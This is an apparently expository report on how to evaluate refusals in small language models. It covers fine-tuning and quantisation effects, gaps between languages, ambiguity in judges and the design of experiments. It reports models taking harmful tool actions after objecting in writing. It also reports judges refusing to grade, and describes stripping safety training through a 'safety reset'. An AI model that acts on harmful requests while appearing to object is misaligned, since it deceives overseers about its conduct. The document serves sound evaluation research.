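Companies often fine-tune small models for their own tasks on harmless data, and the QLoRA results suggest that this can weaken refusals. QLoRA is a popular way to fine-tune a quantised model on modest hardware. After QLoRA training on ordinary chat data, the 8-bit Llama 2 had an attack success rate (ASR) of 41.7%. When the model was quantised to the same precision with AWQ, which involves no training, the ASR was 10.5%, so quantisation alone probably doesn't explain the QLoRA result. Fine-tuning the original 16-bit model on the same data would better isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

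Chen and colleagues repaired most of the damage by training the 4-bit QLoRA version with DPO, using the original model's responses as preferred and the quantised model's as rejected. Its attack success rate fell from 42.3% to 2.4%, while supervised fine-tuning reduced it only to 26.9%. DPO can therefore restore or weaken refusals, depending on the preference pairs.

There is less evidence for models under 5 billion parameters, but it also suggests that safety depends on the training data. DeepSeek fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model on reasoning written by its larger R1 model. Wang and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model was more vulnerable than the original, with an attack success rate (ASR) of 27.1% on plain requests and an average of 28.9% over the 12 methods. Two similar 1.5-billion-parameter models, trained partly on examples of reasoning about safety, averaged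 6.7% and 1.6%. Someone fine-tuning a small model could probably avoid much of the loss in safety by including such examples, but would need to check that the model still answers safe questions.

### Do refusals carry over to other languages?

Microsoft's own tests found that Phi-3.5-mini refused far fewer malicious prompts in Japanese than in German. Wang and colleagues tested other small models by translating their 70 questions into six languages and asking them plainly. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) in English and four of those languages.

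| Model | English | Italian | Chinese | Korean | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 14.3% | 18.6% | 18.6% | 25.7% | 1.4% |
| Phi-4-mini | 14.3% | 20.0% | 17.1% | 25.7% | 5.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 22.9% | 21.4% | 24.3% | 30.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.6% | 12.9% | 4.3% | 10.0% | 1.4% |
| StableLM 2 1.6B Chat | 75.7% | 58.6% | 45.7% | 18.6% | 0.0% |

Both Phi models gave harmful answers to eight more questions in Korean than in English. For one model, that gap is only about 1.7 standard errors, but all four Phi models in the study did worse in Korean. Phi-3-mini officially supports only English, so its result doesn't contradict Microsoft's claims. Phi-4-mini supports Korean, so its result is more concerning. The very low rates of harmful answers in Swahili aren't good evidence of safety, because the models probably couldn't write a useful answer in that language.

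The language of a request can matter even more when a model can use tools. *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 30 models with simulated workplace tools, such as tools for filtering job candidates and deleting files, would carry out 108 plainly unethical requests in five languages. The smallest models had 8 billion parameters, so the results are only indirect evidence about models that fit on a phone.

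The largest gap they highlight was for Llama 3.1 8B. Even with a system prompt telling it to refuse unethical requests, it took harmful actions in 1.2% of English trials and 40.2% of Hindi trials. Most models had much smaller gaps. Under the same system prompt, 14 of the 30 models did worse in Hindi than in English, 4 did better and 12 did equally well in both. The results for Portuguese were similar, but Spanish and Chinese showed no reliable difference from English.

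A language model translated the requests from the original Portuguese, and nobody systematically checked the translations, so errors may explain part of the gap between Hindi and English. Translation is a less likely explanation for the models' worse results in Portuguese.

The system prompt also had a large effect. When Bonás and colleagues removed the ethical instructions, the overall rate of harmful actions rose from 2.8% to 13.6%. A company that replaces a tested system prompt with its own could therefore make a model much less safe without changing its weights.

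In 37.6% of the cases where Llama 3.1 8B made a substantive tool call, the judge model found that Llama had objected in writing but carried out the harmful request anyway. A test that scored only the written replies could have counted many of these cases as refusals.

As in the tests of smaller models, size was a poor predictor of safety. Across all languages and both system prompts, Qwen3-8B took harmful actions in 42.3% of trials and Qwen3-14B in 46.0%. Qwen3.5-9B, a newer model of similar size, did so in 2.5%.

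Bonás and colleagues also tested two of the larger Gemma 4 models, whose developer, Google DeepMind, published safety claims without rates. The 26-billion-parameter model took harmful actions in 0.39% of 6,480 trials and the 31-billion-parameter model in 0.23%. These low rates support Google DeepMind's claim that violations were minimal, at least for this kind of request. The study didn't test earlier Gemma models, so it can't confirm the company's claim of a major improvement over them. It also didn't test E2B, the Gemma 4 model most likely to run on a phone.

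## Can a safety benchmark tell refusal from inability?

A small model can avoid giving harmful instructions by declining the request or by failing to write anything useful. The judge that Wang and colleagues used had no separate label for nonsense, so they also measured how fluent and repetitive the replies were.

Suppose a user asks three models how to break into a neighbour's car.

| Reply | Is it a refusal? | Is it harmful? | Score on a three-level scale |
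|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't help you break into a car." | Yes | No | 1 |
| Accurate step-by-step instructions | No | Yes | 0 |
| "The car door is the door of the car and the car door is" | No | No | 0.5 |

A model may respond to a harmful request with a refusal, gibberish or usable instructions. The attack success rate (ASR) counts only the instructions, so it doesn't distinguish a refusal from gibberish. The refusal rate separates those two but groups gibberish with the instructions. This is the capability-safety confound, in which a single safety score mixes what a model declines to do with what it cannot do. A model that wrote only gibberish would have an ASR of zero, but nobody could tell whether it had learned to refuse. If later training made it more fluent, it might start giving usable instructions.

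### How often do small models give ambiguous replies?

In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Shaik, Li and Luo (2026) measured how common such replies are. They ran five sets of tests on 26 models with 124 million to 4 billion parameters. Four sets contain harmful or risky requests and produced 715,312 judged responses. The fifth, BBQ, is a multiple-choice test of social bias and added 26,000 answers. The sample includes no Phi or Gemma 4 models.

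Each reply to a risky request scores 0 if it is harmful, 1 if it is safe and 0.5 if it is neither. The exact meaning of 0.5 varies between tests.

| Test | Prompts per model | Judge | Meaning of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | GPT-4o | Ambiguous or partial reply |
| SALAD-Bench | 21,318 | MD-Judge | Middling probability of harm |
| HarmBench | 400 | GPT-4o | No compliance, but no explicit refusal |
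| Simple Safety Tests | 100 | GPT-4o | Possibly but not clearly unsafe |

Shaik and colleagues ran all of these benchmarks except SALAD-Bench with HELM Safety, a public testing pipeline that Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues introduced in *HELM Safety* (2024). According to Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench* page, HELM sends HarmBench's requests unchanged, while the original benchmark applies 16 kinds of attack to them. The HarmBench results below are therefore for plain requests.

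Three rates describe a model's results. The harmful-completion rate (HCR) is the share of replies that score 0, the safe-refusal rate (SRR) is the share that score 1, and the ambiguity rate (AR) is the share that score 0.5. They add up to 1, and the mean score is

S_raw = SRR + AR/2.

With GPT-4o as the judge, the ambiguity rate was 0.55 on HarmBench and 0.06 on Simple Safety Tests. These figures cover the 16 models that a second judge also scored. The prompts in Simple Safety Tests are short and obviously unsafe, and even a weak model can usually follow them well enough to answer or refuse.

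The SALAD-Bench results are weaker evidence, although they make up more than three-quarters of the judged responses. The SALAD-Bench judge gives a probability that a reply is unsafe and has no middle label, so Shaik and colleagues created one by choosing two cut-off points for each model from the distribution of the probabilities for that model's replies. This method can give clear replies the middle label. Gemma 2 2B, one of the safest models in the study, had the highest ambiguity rate of any model on SALAD-Bench, at 54%, but only 26% on HarmBench and 17% on AIR-Bench.

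### Is this only a problem for old models?

The sample includes base models such as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, years before developers routinely trained models to refuse. Nobody expects GPT-2 to hold a conversation, so its ambiguous replies are weak evidence about the models that people put on phones today.

The results for individual models partly support this objection. On HarmBench, the nine base models averaged an ambiguity rate of about 80%, while the 17 models with instruction, chat or reasoning training averaged about 42%. On AIR-Bench, the averages were 63% and 20%. The 55% figure for HarmBench is therefore too high for a typical instruct model, but ambiguity persists in models trained to converse.

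| Model, on HarmBench | Harmful | Ambiguous | Safe | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (124M, base) | 1% | 86% | 13% | 0.56 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1% | 40% | 59% | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10% | 23% | 68% | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 13% | 10% | 77% | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen 1.5B | 3% | 92% | 5% | 0.51 |
| Danube2 1.8B | 51% | 34% | 14% | 0.32 |

GPT-2 Small gave harmful replies as rarely as Gemma 3 1B and much less often than Llama 3.2 1B, but its 86% ambiguity rate shows that it mostly failed to respond to the request at all. Judged only by its harmful-completion rate, it could seem to be among the safest models available.

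The two newer 1-billion-parameter models have the same mean score, but Llama gave harmful replies ten times as often as Gemma. Llama also refused more often, and the two differences cancel out in the mean. On these results, a company that mainly wants to avoid harmful output would prefer Gemma, while a researcher who needs a model that clearly refuses might prefer Llama.

The testing setup may have caused some of the ambiguity among instruct models. Shaik and colleagues mention chat templates only for SALAD-Bench. If they left the templates out of the other tests, some instruct models may have replied less clearly than they would in normal use.

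The test setup almost certainly caused the near-zero accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Qwen, the 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model in the table, on BBQ. Each question has three options, and the software let models write only one token, but this model often began with a word such as "Okay" instead of a letter. Guessing would have scored about 33%, so the result can't be a measure of bias. Writing out its reasoning first may also explain the model's 92% ambiguity rate on HarmBench, where replies were limited to 512 tokens. A reasoning model can easily use that many before reaching an answer or a refusal.

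### How ambiguous replies change a ranking

Suppose model A gives harmful replies to 20% of the prompts, ambiguous replies to 60% and safe replies to 20%, while model B gives harmful replies to 40%, ambiguous replies to 10% and safe replies to 50%. Model A ranks as safer than model B if the tester counts ambiguous replies as safe, but less safe if the tester counts them as harmful.

| Treatment of ambiguous replies | Model A | Model B | Leader |
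|---|---|---|---|
| Count each as half safe (the mean score) | 0.50 | 0.55 | B |
| Count them as safe | 0.80 | 0.60 | A |
| Count them as harmful | 0.20 | 0.50 | B |
| Leave them out | 0.50 | 0.56 | B |

A benchmark can reasonably count gibberish as safe because it does no damage, or leave it out because it is no evidence that the model would refuse. *AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reported the share of replies that scored 1, which gives a model no credit for ambiguous replies. This measure works better for the larger models tested, which produce fewer such replies.

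Shaik and colleagues recalculated their rankings under several such treatments. Among the 16 models both judges scored on HarmBench, the gap between a model's best and worst rank averaged 7.4 places. On Simple Safety Tests, it averaged less than one place. The HarmBench ranking therefore depends heavily on a choice by the tester that many readers wouldn't know about.

To allow for ambiguity, Shaik and colleagues propose reporting an adjusted score next to the mean:

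S_adj = S_raw × (1 − AR).

The adjusted score is 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20 for model A and 0.55 × 0.90 = 0.495 for model B. Model B scores more than twice as high as model A even though it gives harmful replies twice as often. The formula mainly rewards clear replies, whether they refuse or help.

The adjusted score can even rise when a model becomes more harmful. If model A replaced some of its gibberish with harmful instructions, so that 30% of its replies were harmful, 50% were gibberish and 20% were refusals, its adjusted score would rise from 0.20 to 0.225. The mean would fall, but the factor 1 − AR would rise by more. Such a change raises the score whenever less than half of a model's replies are harmful, which was true of 25 of the 26 models on HarmBench.

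The same effect appears in the real rankings. Two Danube chat models had the highest harmful-completion rates on HarmBench, at 51% and 47%, and the two lowest mean scores. The adjustment moved each up 14 places, to the middle of the table. GPT-2 Small, with a harmful-completion rate of 1%, fell 11 places. Shaik and colleagues call the adjusted score a diagnostic and don't claim it measures safety. But readers could easily misread it in a ranking, and the three separate rates already contain all the information in it.

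### What makes a reply ambiguous?

Shaik and colleagues found that ambiguous labels were related to features of the models' replies, which suggests that the labels were not just random mistakes by the judge. Ambiguity was more common on prompts where the replies were longer or had higher perplexity, meaning that the wording was harder for another language model to predict. It was less common on prompts where the replies stayed close to the subject and each sentence followed from the one before.

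They also trained classifiers to predict whether a reply would be labeled ambiguous. On HarmBench, the best one had a balanced accuracy of 79%, where guessing would give 50%. In a separate test on six models left out of training, accuracy was 83%, so the classifier had learned more than patterns specific to particular models. Classifiers also transferred fairly well between HarmBench and AIR-Bench but poorly to and from SALAD-Bench, which is another reason to treat SALAD-Bench's middle label separately.

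Across the 26 models, instruction tuning had the strongest correlation with the ambiguity rate (r = −0.49). The correlation with parameter count was weaker (r = −0.27) and not statistically significant. Training a model to follow instructions seems to matter more than making it larger, although the instruct models in the sample also tend to be newer.

These patterns are good evidence that ambiguity reflects ability, but weaker evidence for the study's claim that the scoring pipeline is "demonstrably biased". As Shaik and colleagues acknowledge, a judge may be correct to label an incoherent reply as ambiguous. The mistake comes when someone averages that label into a score and treats the result as a measure of safety. Showing that the judge itself is biased would require human labels for the same replies, which the researchers didn't collect.

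### Do two judges agree?

Shaik and colleagues had Llama 3.1 405B score the HarmBench and Simple Safety Tests replies from 16 of the models, so that they could compare its labels with GPT-4o's. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) defines as

κ = (P_o − P_e)/(1 − P_e),

where P_o is the share of cases on which the judges agree and P_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. The weighted version used here counts a disagreement between neighbouring scores, such as 0.5 and 1, as less serious than one between 0 and 1.

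| | HarmBench | Simple Safety Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Same label | 75% | 81% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| One judge gave 0.5 and the other didn't | 21% | 8% |
| One judge gave 0 and the other gave 1 | 4% | 11% |

Most of the disagreement between the judges on HarmBench involved the "ambiguous" label. On Simple Safety Tests, direct contradictions were more common, so a low ambiguity rate doesn't guarantee that the judges agree about harm.

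Overall agreement also hides a serious disagreement about which HarmBench replies were harmful. GPT-4o labeled 432 of the 6,400 replies harmful and Llama labeled 997, but only 234 replies got that label from both. The harmful-completion rate for the whole group is therefore 6.8% with GPT-4o as judge and 15.6% with Llama. Kappa for harmful replies against all others is only 0.26, partly because kappa tends to be low when a label is rare, as *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* explains. But the counts also show poor agreement, since the judges agreed on only a fifth of the replies that either of them called harmful.

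A judge can also fail to give a label, as Claude did when it refused to grade some of Manacá's test answers. When Kaiyom and colleagues tried Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge of one model's HarmBench replies, it returned a usable score for only 72.8% of them. They chose GPT-4o and Llama partly because those models rarely had this problem. In an initial experiment for *AfriGuard* (2026), a study of safety in African languages, up to 70% of judgments on unsafe prompts in those languages failed or were blocked.

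### How accurate are judges compared with people?

Agreement between judges doesn't show that either is right. Studies that compared judges with people have produced very different results, largely because they tested different kinds of reply.

In some studies, automated judges agreed closely with people. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.86 between a judge and a human annotator on whether 185 replies complied unsafely. For *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), which tests models that process sound and images, the majority vote of five judges matched the majority view of three people on 92.2% of 500 sampled replies.

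*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that automatic judges were much less accurate on harder cases. The study collected 6,642 human labels for replies from four models, including Gemma 3 1B, to harmful requests and jailbreaks. An automatic judge had already flagged all of these replies as harmful, but the human labels agreed in only 1,437 cases, or 22%. The paper gives this share as 78%, which its own counts don't support. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four other judges did little better than guessing. One of them was the HarmBench classifier that Wang and colleagues used for their 59 small models.

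Judges are probably wrong less than half the time in ordinary use. The sample behind these figures left out every reply that the first judge had called safe, and most of those were probably plain refusals that any judge would recognise. But attack success rates depend on the replies that a judge flags, so errors among those replies can greatly distort the rates. The study also found requests on which the judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong, and adding more judges would not correct errors that they all share.

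Judges have particular trouble with useless replies, which are common in small models. *HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng et al., 2025) paired harmful prompts with several kinds of reply, including some that announced a step-by-step guide and then stopped. The judge, GPT-4o, gave these replies an average harm score of 0.961 out of 1 under a set of instructions that told it to count them as safe. With another set of instructions, replies that only repeated the prompt averaged 4.7 on a harm scale from 1 to 5. Inability can therefore make a model look more dangerous as well as safer.

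Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, checked the middle label, which falls between safe and harmful. One author scored 200 replies from Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B using AIR-Bench's rules, without seeing the judge's labels. The author and the judge agreed on 80% of replies when there were two possible labels, but on 49% when there were three. Of the 77 replies that the judge had put in the middle category, the author scored 57 as harmful, 17 as safe and 3 as in between.

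For those two models, counting "ambiguous" replies as safe would have hidden many harmful ones. The same may not be true of GPT-2 or other models that produce real gibberish, and a single human rater can make mistakes. Still, the result is a good reason to read some of the "ambiguous" replies before assuming they are harmless.

Rewriting the judge's instructions may help less than a tester would expect. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judges altered definitions of safety. On one set of prompts, the new definitions required the judges to change more than 15% of their verdicts, but they changed an average of 5%. The judges followed the new definitions more than twice as well when the instructions asked them to sort the same prompts into "1" and "2" without mentioning safety. They seem to have relied on an idea of safety from their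 training, which had less influence when the word was absent. The experiment didn't test instructions about incoherent replies, so judges might follow those more easily.

### Separating ability from refusal

Researchers don't agree on how to count incoherent replies. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) instructs its judge to label a reply safe if it is a refusal or is incoherent, repetitive or nonsensical. The judge's labels matched human ones about 94% of the time. This rule is reasonable for measuring how much harmful text a model produces, but it can't show whether the model has learned to refuse, however accurately the judge applies it. *AfriGuard* doesn't accept incoherence as evidence of safe behaviour.

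*AfriGuard* labels safety and language quality separately, so a reply can be marked safe but badly written, or fluent but unsafe. *Omni-SafetyBench* records both whether the model understood the request and whether its reply was harmful. Separate labels let a reader see whether a low rate of harmful replies came from refusals or from confusion.

Even an explicit refusal can reflect inability. A model might decline to explain how to make a poison because the request is dangerous or because it doesn't know how. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), which tests models that answer from retrieved documents, therefore sorts refusals by whether the model cited safety or a lack of information. The distinction isn't always clear from the text. In one reply that the judge classified as "other", Phi-4 said it could not be relied on for definitive information about elections. *RAG-Safety-Bench* describes this as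 probably a safety refusal, but the wording sounds like an admission of ignorance.

Fluent but incorrect instructions are harder still to classify. A small model might agree to explain how to make a weapon and get every step wrong. The human labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted such a reply as harmful because the model had tried to help. *HarmMetric Eval* defines a reply as harmful only if it would help someone carry out the request. Someone estimating the danger from a particular model needs to know whether its instructions work. For a study of refusals, whether the model complied matters more, because a more capable model with the same training might get the steps right.

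## How should a small model be used as the subject of a refusal or safety evaluation?

A refusal evaluation may be about one model, a way of training models, or language models in general. These subjects need different experiments, so the researcher should decide which to study before choosing models or prompts.

| Question | What to test | A common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Is this model safe enough for our app? | The exact build, system prompt and languages that users will get | Testing the original weights when the app uses a 4-bit version |
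| Does one training method teach refusal better than another? | Versions that start from the same checkpoint and differ only in the method | Comparing two companies' finished models |
| Do language models in general behave this way? | Several model families, each in several sizes | Counting many versions of one model as independent evidence |

More prompts can't make up for too few models. A thousand prompts would measure one model precisely but provide little evidence about any other.

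The question also determines which requests belong in the test. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) covers 44 categories of unsafe request, and developers disagree about some of them. For example, GPT-4 answered most requests for advice on adult content, while Gemini and Claude models refused most of them. A researcher who wants to know whether safety training failed should use only requests that the developer meant the model to refuse. *SORRY-Bench* also leaves out requests that a model could answer safely without refusing, such as a question about why humanity should not be eliminated.

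### Choose models by their training

A published safety score is a poor guide to which small models make good subjects. Gemma 3 1B gave harmful replies to 1% of the HarmBench requests in Shaik and colleagues' tests, but it produced harmful content for 54% of the 137 prompts in *SafeTune* (2026), which used default sampling settings and no system prompt. DeepSeek-R1's 1.5-billion-parameter version clearly refused only 5% of the HarmBench requests, but in *SafeTune* it often gave a plain one-sentence refusal and produced harmful content for 8 of the 137 prompts. The prompts, judges and settings differed, so neither set of results is necessarily wrong, but someone choosing a model that reliably refuses would reach opposite conclusions from the two.

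A model with documented training is a better choice. The developers of OLMo 3, a family of open models, released checkpoints from each training stage, so outsiders can see when refusals appeared. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve of the 7-billion-parameter checkpoints. On SORRY-Bench, 39.0% of the base model's answers were unsafe. In the branch trained for ordinary conversation, supervised fine-tuning cut that rate to 3.0%, DPO raised it, and reinforcement learning brought it back down to 3.9%.

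The base model's result also shows why an evaluation needs an untuned control. Although nobody had trained this model to refuse, 61% of its recorded answers gave no harmful help. A researcher who tested only a finished model might credit all its harmless answers to safety training.

A base model needs a different prompt format because it has never learned a chat template. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* presented each request to OLMo 3's base model as a simple transcript with user and assistant labels, and cut off the reply if the model began writing the user's next message.

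Many small models come only in versions that have already had some safety training, which complicates any test of a new method. If one model refuses 40% of harmful requests at the start and another refuses 85%, the first has far more room to improve, and the final refusal rates will reflect the developers' safety training as well as the researcher's method.

In *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (March 2026), Saha, Halder and colleagues removed their models' earlier safety training before testing whether the models could learn safe behaviour from other models' scores, without human labels. They fine-tuned four instruct models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, each on 15,582 harmful questions with harmful answers. This "safety reset" changed the models' results on four general ability tests by less than 1% on average, so it doesn't seem to have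 damaged them in other ways.

The team then trained copies of each reset model in two ways. In their method, software kept generating new attacks based on the model's failures, and automated judges scored the replies to create preference pairs. The team trained the comparison copies on a fixed set of about 70,000 human-labeled preference examples. On prompts designed to draw out harmful content, the team's method improved the average safety score by 41.2% over the reset models and by 17.1% over the comparison copies, with 6 to 11 times less data.

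The 17.1% figure is the better measure of the method, because both copies started from the same point. The 41.2% figure partly measures recovery from damage the researchers had just done. Both figures are changes in an automated score, not in the refusal rate. Human raters found a smaller safety advantage of 7.9% over the comparison copies.

A reset model also differs from one that never had safety training, because it has learned to comply. Saha and colleagues warn that their method may perform differently on models already tuned for safety. A researcher using this approach should therefore test the original release, the reset model and the retrained model, and confirm that the reset removed the refusals. Keeping the reset weights private would be sensible.

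### Fix and publish the setup

The researcher should choose the checkpoint, numerical precision, chat template, system prompt, thinking mode, sampling settings and token limit before the main test, then publish them with the results. Each can change how often a small model refuses. For example, earlier tests found that a 4-bit version may refuse more or less often than the original.

Using the wrong chat template can make a small model give answers unrelated to the question. Menezes and colleagues tested an early version of Manacá with templates designed for other model families. The average probability it gave to the tokens it generated fell from 0.656 to 0.347, and it answered a question about photosynthesis by describing a photograph. They used only a few questions and hadn't yet trained the model for safety, so this wasn't a test of refusals. But a harmful request in the wrong template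 could easily produce a similarly unrelated answer. When they later compared Manacá with four other models, they used each model's own template where one was available.

The template used in training can affect refusals too. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) studied distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. The training data contained ordinary instructions with no harmful content. Before distillation, Gemma 2 2B had an attack success rate of 16% on SORRY-Bench. Afterwards, the rate was 51% if the training data used the chat template and 19% if it was plain text. All the models were tested with the chat template.

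Budathoki and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to the student's template. Their results suggest that the combination of student and teacher templates matters more, because the rate was only 18% when the student used the chat template and the teacher didn't. Either way, anyone who fine-tunes a small model before a safety test should report the training format, even if the data was harmless.

System prompts can make a model refuse more without making it any better at recognising harm. A measure from psychology, signal detection theory, separates the two. If H is the share of unsafe prompts that the model refuses and F is the share of safe prompts that it refuses, then

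d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means that the model's refusals separate unsafe prompts from safe ones better. A lower c means that the model is readier to refuse anything. On Microsoft's XSTest figures, d′ is 1.41 for Phi-3-mini and 2.87 for Llama-3 8B, although their refusal rates on unsafe prompts were only 6.5 points apart.

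In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) applied this measure to 13 models and 72 system prompts. The models included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and the smallest, Nemotron 3 Nano, has 4 billion parameters. The average c was 0.30 under prompts that emphasised refusing and 0.55 under prompts that emphasised answering, and it was lower under the refusing prompts in all 13 models. The average d′ changed much less, ranging from 2.25 to 2.46 across the prompt types that differed significantly. More explicit instructions also made the models readier to refuse, with no significant change in d′. So if a new system prompt raises the refusal rate, the researcher should expect over-refusals to rise as well.

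A safety warning can make a small model pass on more harmful requests. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tested whether models would pass 296 harmful requests to a retrieval tool. Adding a standard safety warning to the system prompt raised the share passed on from 67.2% to 82.4% for Qwen2.5-3B, but lowered it from 48.6% to 43.9% for Qwen2.5-14B and from 88.9% to 75.0% for Llama 3.1 8B.

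Thinking mode matters for similar reasons. Qwen3 models can run with it on or off using the same weights, so Latif and colleagues could isolate its effect. The table shows the share of final answers that their judge labelled unsafe.

| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 47.1% | 52.8% | +5.7 points |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 31.7% | 40.8% | +9.1 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.4% | 18.9% | +2.5 points |
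| Qwen3-8B | 18.3% | 20.0% | +1.7 points |

The change for the 8-billion-parameter model could be due to chance. The unsafe rate rose by 5 to 13 points when the researchers also counted harmful content in the reasoning, which users of an open model can usually read. They ran the two larger models at 4-bit precision and the two smaller ones at 16-bit, so the table is better evidence about the effect of thinking mode than about the effect of model size.

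Switching off a model's thinking mode doesn't always stop it from reasoning. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) found that with thinking off, Qwen3-8B still wrote an average of 4,062 tokens per answer on a mathematics competition, compared with 11,394 with it on. A researcher should therefore read some of the replies to check that the setting worked.

The token limit needs a similar check. When Menezes and colleagues limited replies to 512 tokens, up to 32% were cut off, so they ran all five models again with a limit of 1,024. The same limit also allows some models more text than others, because models divide words into tokens differently.

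### Pair harmful prompts with safe ones

Two training methods can produce models that refuse harmful prompts at similar rates but differ widely in how often they answer safe ones. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared ways of writing the 512 safety examples used to train Llama 3.1 8B. One version of the model was trained on bare refusal statements and another on explanations of why a request was a problem. Both complied with 4% or fewer of the harmful requests in two test sets, but the version trained on refusal statements answered only 32% of XSTest's safe prompts, while the one trained on explanations answered 75%.

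Each harmful prompt should have a safe partner that calls for the same skills. For example, the harmful prompt might ask for a message from a bank persuading customers to send in their PINs, and the safe one for a message persuading them never to share their PINs. Both require short, persuasive writing in an official style. If a model writes the safe message well and declines to write the harmful one, its refusal probably isn't due to poor writing ability. If it produces nonsense for both, the harmful prompt provides no evidence about refusal.

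Disguised requests need their own controls. Latif and colleagues note that a model may fail to answer an encoded request because it can't decode it. A harmless question in the same encoding would show whether the model can decode it.

Safe prompts that are paired with harmful ones resemble them by design, so a model will refuse them more often than ordinary questions. A developer who wants to know how often typical users will be refused unnecessarily should also test a set of everyday prompts and report the refusal rate on those separately.

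The harmful prompts also need variety. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) used ten prompts from each of 14 categories of harm, plus 60 from real conversations with chatbots. It limited how many of those 60 could come from any one category so that the most common kinds of harm would not dominate the average.

### Record four outcomes

For harmful prompts, four labels cover most replies.

| Label | Meaning |
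|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines and doesn't go on to help |
| Harmful completion | The model gives substantial help, even if it apologises first |
| Harmless failure | The reply makes sense but neither refuses nor gives harmful help |
| Incoherence | The reply is garbled, endlessly repetitive or cut off before an answer |

The same labels work for safe prompts if "useful answer" replaces "harmful completion". Keeping the last two labels separate from refusals avoids confounding capability with safety.

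Searching for stock phrases such as "I can't help" is too crude a way to assign these labels. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) compared such a search with a judge model. For the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the share of replies that the judge labelled harmless was about 34 percentage points higher than the share containing one of 22 refusal phrases, because many replies were incoherent. With some other models, the search also counted replies as refusals when they apologised and then gave the harmful content.

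Missing answers can greatly change the unsafe-answer rate measured for a reasoning model. Latif and colleagues recorded a final answer from VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, for only 63.8% of the prompts in one benchmark, and 18.3% of those answers were unsafe. Counting the missing answers as safe would have lowered the rate to 11.7%, even though the model had not refused any more prompts.

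More labels would capture more detail but may make the labeling less reliable. Gupta and Tanwisuth used six labels, including one for clarifying questions and one for safe alternatives. A human rater agreed with the automated label on only 72 of 105 replies (68.6%), and most of the disagreements involved safe alternatives. The replies came from leading commercial models, and a small model's replies could be harder to classify.

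The researchers hid the original request from their judge so that what the prompt was meant to elicit wouldn't influence it. In a study of harm, the judge should see the request, because the same sentence can be harmless in one context and dangerous in another. The judge shouldn't see which model or training method produced the reply.

Two people should then independently label a random sample from each of the judge's categories. A single random sample of all the replies might contain very few harmful completions, which are often the most important to get right.

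### Use enough prompts

With 200 prompts and a refusal rate of 75%, the standard error is 3.1 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 69% to 81%. That is enough to distinguish a model that usually refuses from one that rarely does, but not two models with similar refusal rates. Estimates for individual topics are much less precise. With ten prompts in a category, the interval would extend about 27 points each way.

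To compare two models, the researcher should decide how small a difference the test needs to detect. If each model gets its own set of prompts, the number needed per model is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/δ²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the expected refusal rates and δ is the difference between them. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. For rates of 75% and 80%, n is 7.85 × 0.3475/0.0025, or about 1,100 prompts per model.

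Giving both models the same prompts usually reduces this number. The formula becomes roughly

n = 7.85 × D/δ²,

where D is the share of prompts that one model refuses and the other doesn't. If D is 15%, the researcher needs about 470 prompts to detect a five-point difference. If D is 25%, the number is about 785. A small pilot can provide an estimate of D.

These formulas assume that prompts are independent, but 500 prompts made by rewording 50 requests are not, so they provide less evidence than 500 separate ones. Detecting rare harms also takes a large test. If a model gives no harmful completions on 200 prompts, its true rate of producing them could still be about 1.5%.

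A model can also give different responses to the same prompt. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that single replies agreed with the overall result from repeated sampling 98.7% of the time at temperature 0, but only 90.3% at temperature 1. The paper recommends sampling at least three replies per prompt.

Even at a temperature of zero, the ranking of models can change between runs. Latif and colleagues tested the same models twice at temperature zero, with the same recorded settings. One retrained model's unsafe rate was 3.0 points higher than the original model's in the first run and 5.5 points lower in the second. For their main comparison, they switched to averaging over eight sampled replies per prompt.

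### Hold back the test prompts

People who tune a model shouldn't see the final test's prompts or scores until they have finished. Latif and colleagues kept their 200 test prompts out of training but acknowledge testing earlier exploratory versions on them. If those results influenced later choices, the final method may suit these prompts unusually well. The same Claude model also scored replies during both training and the main test, so the tuned model could have learned to satisfy that particular judge.

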